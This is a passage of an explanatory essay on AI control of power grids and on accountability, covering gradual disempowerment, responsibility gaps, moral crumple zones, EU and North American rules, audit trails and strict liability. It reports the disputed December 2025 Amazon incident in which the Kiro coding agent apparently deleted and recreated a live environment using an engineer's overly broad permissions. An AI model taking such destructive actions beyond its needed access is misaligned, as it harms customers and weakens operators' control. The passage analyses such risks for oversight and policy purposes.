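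A company can keep the ability to return to human control, but doing so costs money. It could pay for 400 megawatts of standby generation in the region, and once a year lower the lines to 1,000 megawatts and let its operators run them. Under a stricter option that Bainbridge described, if people must check the details of a machine's decisions, the machine has to decide by methods, and at a pace, that they can follow, even if another way would be more efficient. For these two lines, that would mean never using the extra 400 megawatts. Any estimate of what delegation saves should include such costs, but a company under pressure to cut spending will be tempted to leave them out, since standby generation and annual drills seem wasteful while the AI is working.

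### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from single companies to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour, for example, has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

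If AI does the work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less, as some oil states do now. Problems in one area would spread to others, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend money on changing laws and opinions. Eventually people might be unable to influence what happens to them, perhaps permanently. This could happen without any AI seeking power, as long as companies and governments kept choosing the more competitive option.

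Two of the pressures they describe apply directly to infrastructure. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to those that don't. People also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so the loss of skill could begin before AI can do the work. A student who thinks AI will run the grid in ten years, for example, has little reason to train as an operator now.

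Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if nobody earned wages, the machines' owners would still receive the profits. Power would then be concentrated among a few people, which is a serious but different danger. For all of humanity to lose out, the AI would probably have to be misaligned, pursuing goals other than those people want. Handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be an improvement. The critique adds that a slow process gives people time to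 study and respond to the problem as it develops, with AI's help.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include every feedback that would speed the process up and none that would slow it down. He argues that societies notice what is happening to them, and that people organise, resist and change course. He expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before its most advanced form arrives, so he thinks the process is unlikely to go smoothly.

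These are all forecasts, and no data can settle them yet. But the advice to respond as problems develop is weaker for infrastructure than for society in general, because delegation may erode the ability to respond. The grid company with 11 ageing experts has fewer options than it had with 60. Jedlička is right that people push back, as San Francisco's officials did after driverless cars blocked their streets during the power cut. But Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars request human help less often.

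## Accountability when an AI controls the system

After the San Francisco power cut, city officials knew whom to question about the stalled cars, because Waymo develops the driving software, runs the fleet and directs the remote staff. Control of a power grid could be split among several companies. One might train the AI controller, a second install it, and a third own the lines and employ the operator who approves the controller's actions. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegation makes it less clear who is responsible among designers, operators and owners.

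### Answerability, liability and reconstruction

Accountability can mean being answerable for an outcome, so that others can fairly demand an explanation and criticise the decision. It can mean being legally liable, so that a court or regulator can order a payment or impose a penalty. It can also mean that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

The 2003 blackout shows that a company can be found responsible for an outage without being penalized for it. Investigators reconstructed the blackout almost minute by minute and traced it to FirstEnergy's failures. But NERC's reliability standards were voluntary at the time, so the company paid no fine for breaking them.

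After New York City's blackout of 1977, a jury found the power company, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court ruled that a 77-year-old tenant who had fallen on dark stairs could not sue the company, because his landlord held the contract for lighting the stairs and the court wanted to keep the company's liability to millions of people within limits. The blackout did not involve AI, so a case in which nobody has to pay doesn't by itself prove that AI has created a new problem.

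### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines do create one. His argument runs as follows.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets this condition. If the machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for how it behaves, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is.
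3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour through experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control what it will do.
4. Neither of them can therefore fairly take the blame for what it does as a result of that learning.

Nobody would then be responsible for some of the harm. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

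The third premise fits some AI controllers better than others. A trained network no longer learns once engineers freeze it, but it can still behave unexpectedly in situations nobody tested. A language-model agent is even harder to predict.

The main objection is that people don't have to predict a particular error to be responsible for it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that tests show a controller will make about 365 wrong decisions a year and its reviewers will miss 73 of them. Nobody can say which line the controller will wrongly switch out, or when. But the executives who install it know that such errors will happen, and they could have chosen another controller, tighter limits or none at all. Their decision to deploy it therefore meets Matthias's first condition. The ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap will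 appear only if people choose arrangements that leave one.

A defender of Matthias can answer that taking a risk is different from causing a death. If the supplier tested carefully, the owner set sensible limits and the regulator approved them, everyone may have acted reasonably, and nobody seems to deserve blame if the controller still cuts power to a hospital.

This is also true of fixed automation. In the Amazon outage of October 2025, for example, every program followed its instructions. People can still be answerable without being blameworthy. The owner of the grid can owe the hospital an explanation, compensation and a safer system even if the original decision was sound. Infrastructure usually belongs to a licensed company that can be identified, so in this setting the objection to Matthias succeeds against his strongest claim. A practical problem remains, because each company in the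 chain can say that another made the decisive choice.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried more about the wrong person taking the blame than about nobody taking it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened.

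In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, a relief valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Early accounts blamed them, although the panel's designers had given them a misleading display.

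Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but the automation had done most of the flying, and they had only minutes to diagnose a rare fault. Fifteen of the 16 pilots in the simulator study described earlier made significant errors on a similar task.

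Sometimes the operator deserves part of the blame. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while the safety driver, who could have been watching the road, was looking away. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's theory gives a reason to ask why so little of the legal blame fell on the company.

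To decide whether an operator is in a moral crumple zone, an investigator has to compare the operator's share of the blame with their share of the control. An operator with 20 seconds to approve a switching plan, no simulation and a supervisor who complained about every rejection had very little control, and much less than an operator who ignored a clear warning for ten minutes.

### The Amazon agent dispute

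In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had contributed to at least two outages. Its main case was a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services involving Kiro, an agent that can write code and change live computer systems. This was separate from the much larger outage of October 2025.

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the December interruption to Reuters reporters Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh, but the company disputes much of the rest. The table compares Amazon's statements with those of the newspaper's anonymous sources, as given in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

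| Point | Amazon | The newspaper's sources |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region in mainland China | A system used by customers |
| Duration | "Brief" | 13 hours |
| The agent's part | A coincidence that AI tools were involved | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment |
| Cause | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected | The agent had the engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change |
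| Second outage | None at the cloud division | One involving another Amazon AI tool |

An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire that the second outage had happened elsewhere in the company. Both sides therefore accept that one cloud service failed, that an AI tool was involved and that access was too broad. The public evidence doesn't establish what command the agent ran, or whether the engineer saw it before it ran.

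Matthias's argument fits this case poorly. People had decided what Kiro could access, and narrower permissions would have prevented the outage whatever the agent did, even if nobody could have predicted that it would delete that particular environment. One of the newspaper's sources, a senior employee, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", and Amazon blames the access settings. If either is right, people had enough knowledge and control to be responsible.

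Elish's idea fits better, though not completely. By citing "user error", Amazon attributes the cause to the person nearest the machine. It also says the role was broader than expected, so the cause could lie with whoever set up the role, possibly someone else. According to the company, Kiro asks for authorisation by default and users configure what it may do. If the engineer turned off the authorisation requests, they had real control, but "user error" would be a poor description if a manager or a standard setting had done so.

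Besides blaming the engineer, the company now requires peer review for access to live systems, although The Stack notes that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The new rule suggests that one engineer's judgment had been too weak a safeguard. It doesn't prove that AI caused the outage, since a second reviewer would also catch mistakes made by hand.

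A similar argument followed in March, after several failures of Amazon's shopping website. Amazon said that AI was involved in only one, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It attributed the damage to a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the phrase before a meeting. The deletion could have hidden a cause or corrected a mistake, and outsiders can't tell which without the incident records, which Amazon holds.

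### The EU's AI Act

A company using AI to run a power grid would have more legal duties than one using it to track costs. The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in infrastructure these are AI systems used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

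Whether an AI system is high-risk therefore depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". An AI that disconnects a line before it overheats has a protective function and would probably count as one. An AI that chooses the cheapest mix of power stations is harder to classify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, infrastructure systems with no direct protective function are not high-risk. But a bad choice of power stations could still leave a region short of power.

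The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition. According to its preamble, the term should cover only systems that could harm people's health and safety, or property. According to the law firm Cooley, products whose AI only assists users or improves performance won't automatically be high-risk if a malfunction would pose no such danger. A company that wants to keep its scheduling AI out of the high-risk class would have to show that the AI's failures are harmless, which is difficult on a grid. Adding a human approver won't keep the AI out of that class, because Cuatrecasas reports that the draft guidelines classify a system only by its intended purpose.

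Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias. The company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act allows fully automated operation, as Sharma and Pursiainen point out, and does not require a person to approve every action.

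These duties give some protection against a moral crumple zone, because a company that gives an operator a stop button but no training would break the law. But the experiments described earlier give reasons to doubt that this kind of oversight catches errors.

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them for critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027. Cooley attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to show compliance. Equipment on the market by the new date is exempt as long as its design does not materially change. This exemption suits a relay better than an AI controller, which its owner may retrain every few months. Regulators will have to decide how much retraining counts as a material change in design.

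In the meantime, Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* explains, grid companies still have to follow the EU's cybersecurity and resilience laws, as well as energy law and technical safety requirements. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, but that right excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that an AI disconnects can't use it to find out why.

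### The EU's product liability rules

Compensation falls under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI systems. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A company that develops an AI controller for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

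The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. That could be nearly impossible with a neural network, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

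The directive covers only part of the harm from a blackout. Suppose a defective controller sends a surge through a neighbourhood and then cuts its power. A resident who is injured when a medical device stops could claim from the manufacturer, and so could a family whose television burns out. A bakery could not claim for a day's lost sales. It also could not claim for its ovens, because the directive excludes property used only for business. It would have to rely on a contract or on national law, which may require it to prove negligence. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

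### North American standards and official guidance

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) standards have been mandatory in the United States since 2007, and most Canadian provinces enforce them too. They define a system operator as an individual who runs or directs the grid in real time from a control centre. Companies must fill these positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. An AI can't hold one, so it can't replace the certified operator on shift.

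The standards allow machines to act. Automatic generation control adjusts power stations all day without human commands, and an AI controller might do the same under a certified operator's authority. NERC recommends in a white paper that people make the final decision, but this recommendation is not binding. A company that breaks a standard can be fined more than $1 million per violation per day. Because the fine falls on the company rather than the operator, the operator is less likely to take the legal blame for the AI's failures, but could still be blamed in an internal inquiry or the press.

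Government agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published joint guidance in December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance recommends that companies understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. Under the guidance, people remain responsible for safety, and companies are advised not to leave safety decisions to language models. It creates no legal duties, but a court or regulator might use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

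### New York's reporting rule

New York's regulators don't know what AI the state's utilities are using, so on 17 September 2026 the Public Service Commission voted to require utilities to report on their AI twice a year. The inquiry covers gas, water and electricity companies (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

New York utilities must explain how they use AI and what type of model they use, such as conventional machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the country. Rory Christian, who chairs the commission, said AI had already brought benefits but that new tools carry risks. Regulators mentioned privacy and the possibility that models will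 generate false information.

*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists equipment inspections, models of power cuts and customer service as uses of AI, none of which puts it in charge of the grid. An inventory of the models utilities use will still be useful if that changes. For example, if six utilities report using the same underlying model, the commission will know that they might share a flaw. But an inventory can't show what a model did at a particular time.

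The expert who spoke to Wilden in October doubted that most utilities could retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. This is one person's judgment, but it suggests that the law on responsibility may be clearer than the facts needed to apply it.

### Audit trails

Recording what a simple controller did takes little storage. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested used 50 measurements and chose 12 settings every five minutes, which comes to 17,856 numbers a day. If engineers save those numbers along with the exact version of each network and the limits in force, they can rerun any decision.

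A language-model agent is harder to rerun. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, configuration and policies as well as its model, which may give different answers to the same input. The supplier may also have replaced the model by the time investigators arrive. Because the company can't count on reproducing the agent's behaviour, it has to save what the agent read and did. In Amazon's March incident, the important record would be the wiki page as it stood when the tool read it, before anyone corrected it.

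The right records could also settle much of the dispute over the December outage.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The role's permissions, with the name of whoever set them | Whether the engineer or someone else left access too broad |
| Kiro's settings | Whether anyone had turned off the request for authorisation |
| The engineer's instructions and the agent's commands | Whether the agent chose to delete the environment or carried out an order |
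| What the engineer saw, and for how long | Whether the engineer had a real chance to stop it |

The last record matters most to an operator who might otherwise take all the blame. Companies often log who clicked "approve" and when, but that isn't enough to judge the operator fairly.

An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's Kiro team. Of the agent's calls to other software, 96.9% only read data, so most of its work can't break anything. In one case, it produced a diagnosis with supporting evidence in under 14 minutes, and an engineer decided what to do. Such a diagnosis is useful, but investigators would also need the underlying queries and results to check it.

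The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short. CrowdStrike's flaw was on customers' machines for five months before it caused a crash, and the final report on the Iberian blackout came almost 11 months after the event. A company would presumably save its logs from the day of a blackout, but it might already have deleted those from the previous year, when the controller began to behave oddly.

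Someone outside the company also needs access to the logs. Aviation authorities take the flight recorders after a crash, so the airline doesn't decide what the public learns. No authority did the same after the Amazon outages, which were too small to justify a public investigation. The stakes would be far higher in a blackout, and a grid company that controlled the only record of it would have the same advantage over its critics as Amazon had.

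### Named officers and audits

Making one named officer responsible makes it harder for several companies to blame one another. Britain uses this approach in banking, where regulators can penalise a senior manager for a breach in their area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A grid company could name one executive to approve each AI controller, its permissions and its limits. If a controller had access to far more equipment than it needed, that executive would have to explain why.

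Requiring an executive to sign off on deployment answers Matthias directly, because it attaches responsibility to a decision that a person does control. It works only if the executive can refuse. An executive who signs the form but can't delay the project, read the test results or switch the controller off is another crumple zone, blamed like the operator for failures they had little power to prevent.

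Audits can find problems before anyone has to take the blame. An auditor could check whether the AI's permissions match its job. The auditor could also choose 20 of its past actions at random and ask the company to reconstruct each one. If the company could reconstruct only 12, it would discover the missing records before it needed them to investigate a blackout. The test would also show whether the expert's remark about utilities is right.

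An audit is out of date as soon as the AI changes. If a company is audited yearly but updates its AI monthly, the auditor sees only one of every 12 versions. Auditors can therefore give more assurance about things that change slowly, such as fixed limits, access rules and the manual fallback, than about the AI itself.

### Strict liability

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm whether or not anyone can prove that it was careless. Victims don't have to find the flaw in a neural network, and the company has a reason to look for flaws before they cause harm.

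Suppose an AI controller saves a company $20 million a year but once every 50 years causes a blackout that does $5 billion of harm to other people. The harm averages $100 million a year, five times the savings.

| Rule | Average payments per year | Company's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove fault, and succeed one time in ten | $10 million | Gains $10 million |
| Strict liability | $100 million | Loses $80 million |
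| Strict liability, but the company can pay only $1 billion | $20 million | Breaks even |

A company that is liable only when it is at fault can profit from an AI controller that does more harm than good. Strict liability, which makes the company pay whether or not it was at fault, removes that profit unless the company would go bankrupt before paying for all the damage. Lawmakers can deal with this by requiring insurance. International agreements on nuclear power make a plant's operator strictly liable and require it to carry insurance or other financial security, though they usually allow its liability to be capped. An insurer that could lose billions would also want to inspect the controller's logs.

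However, strict liability could keep a safer controller out of use if it applied only to AI. Suppose human operators cause the same $5 billion blackout once every 25 years, or $200 million of harm a year. If victims of human error have to prove fault and succeed one time in ten, the company pays an average of $20 million a year. Switching to the AI would halve the harm but cost the company $80 million a year after savings, so it would keep its operators. If strict liability covered human error too, the company would pay $200 million a year for its operators' blackouts and would have good reason to switch.

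Strict liability does not establish who made the mistake. After a blackout, an insurer could compensate every victim while the company still blamed the operator, who would need the records to show otherwise.
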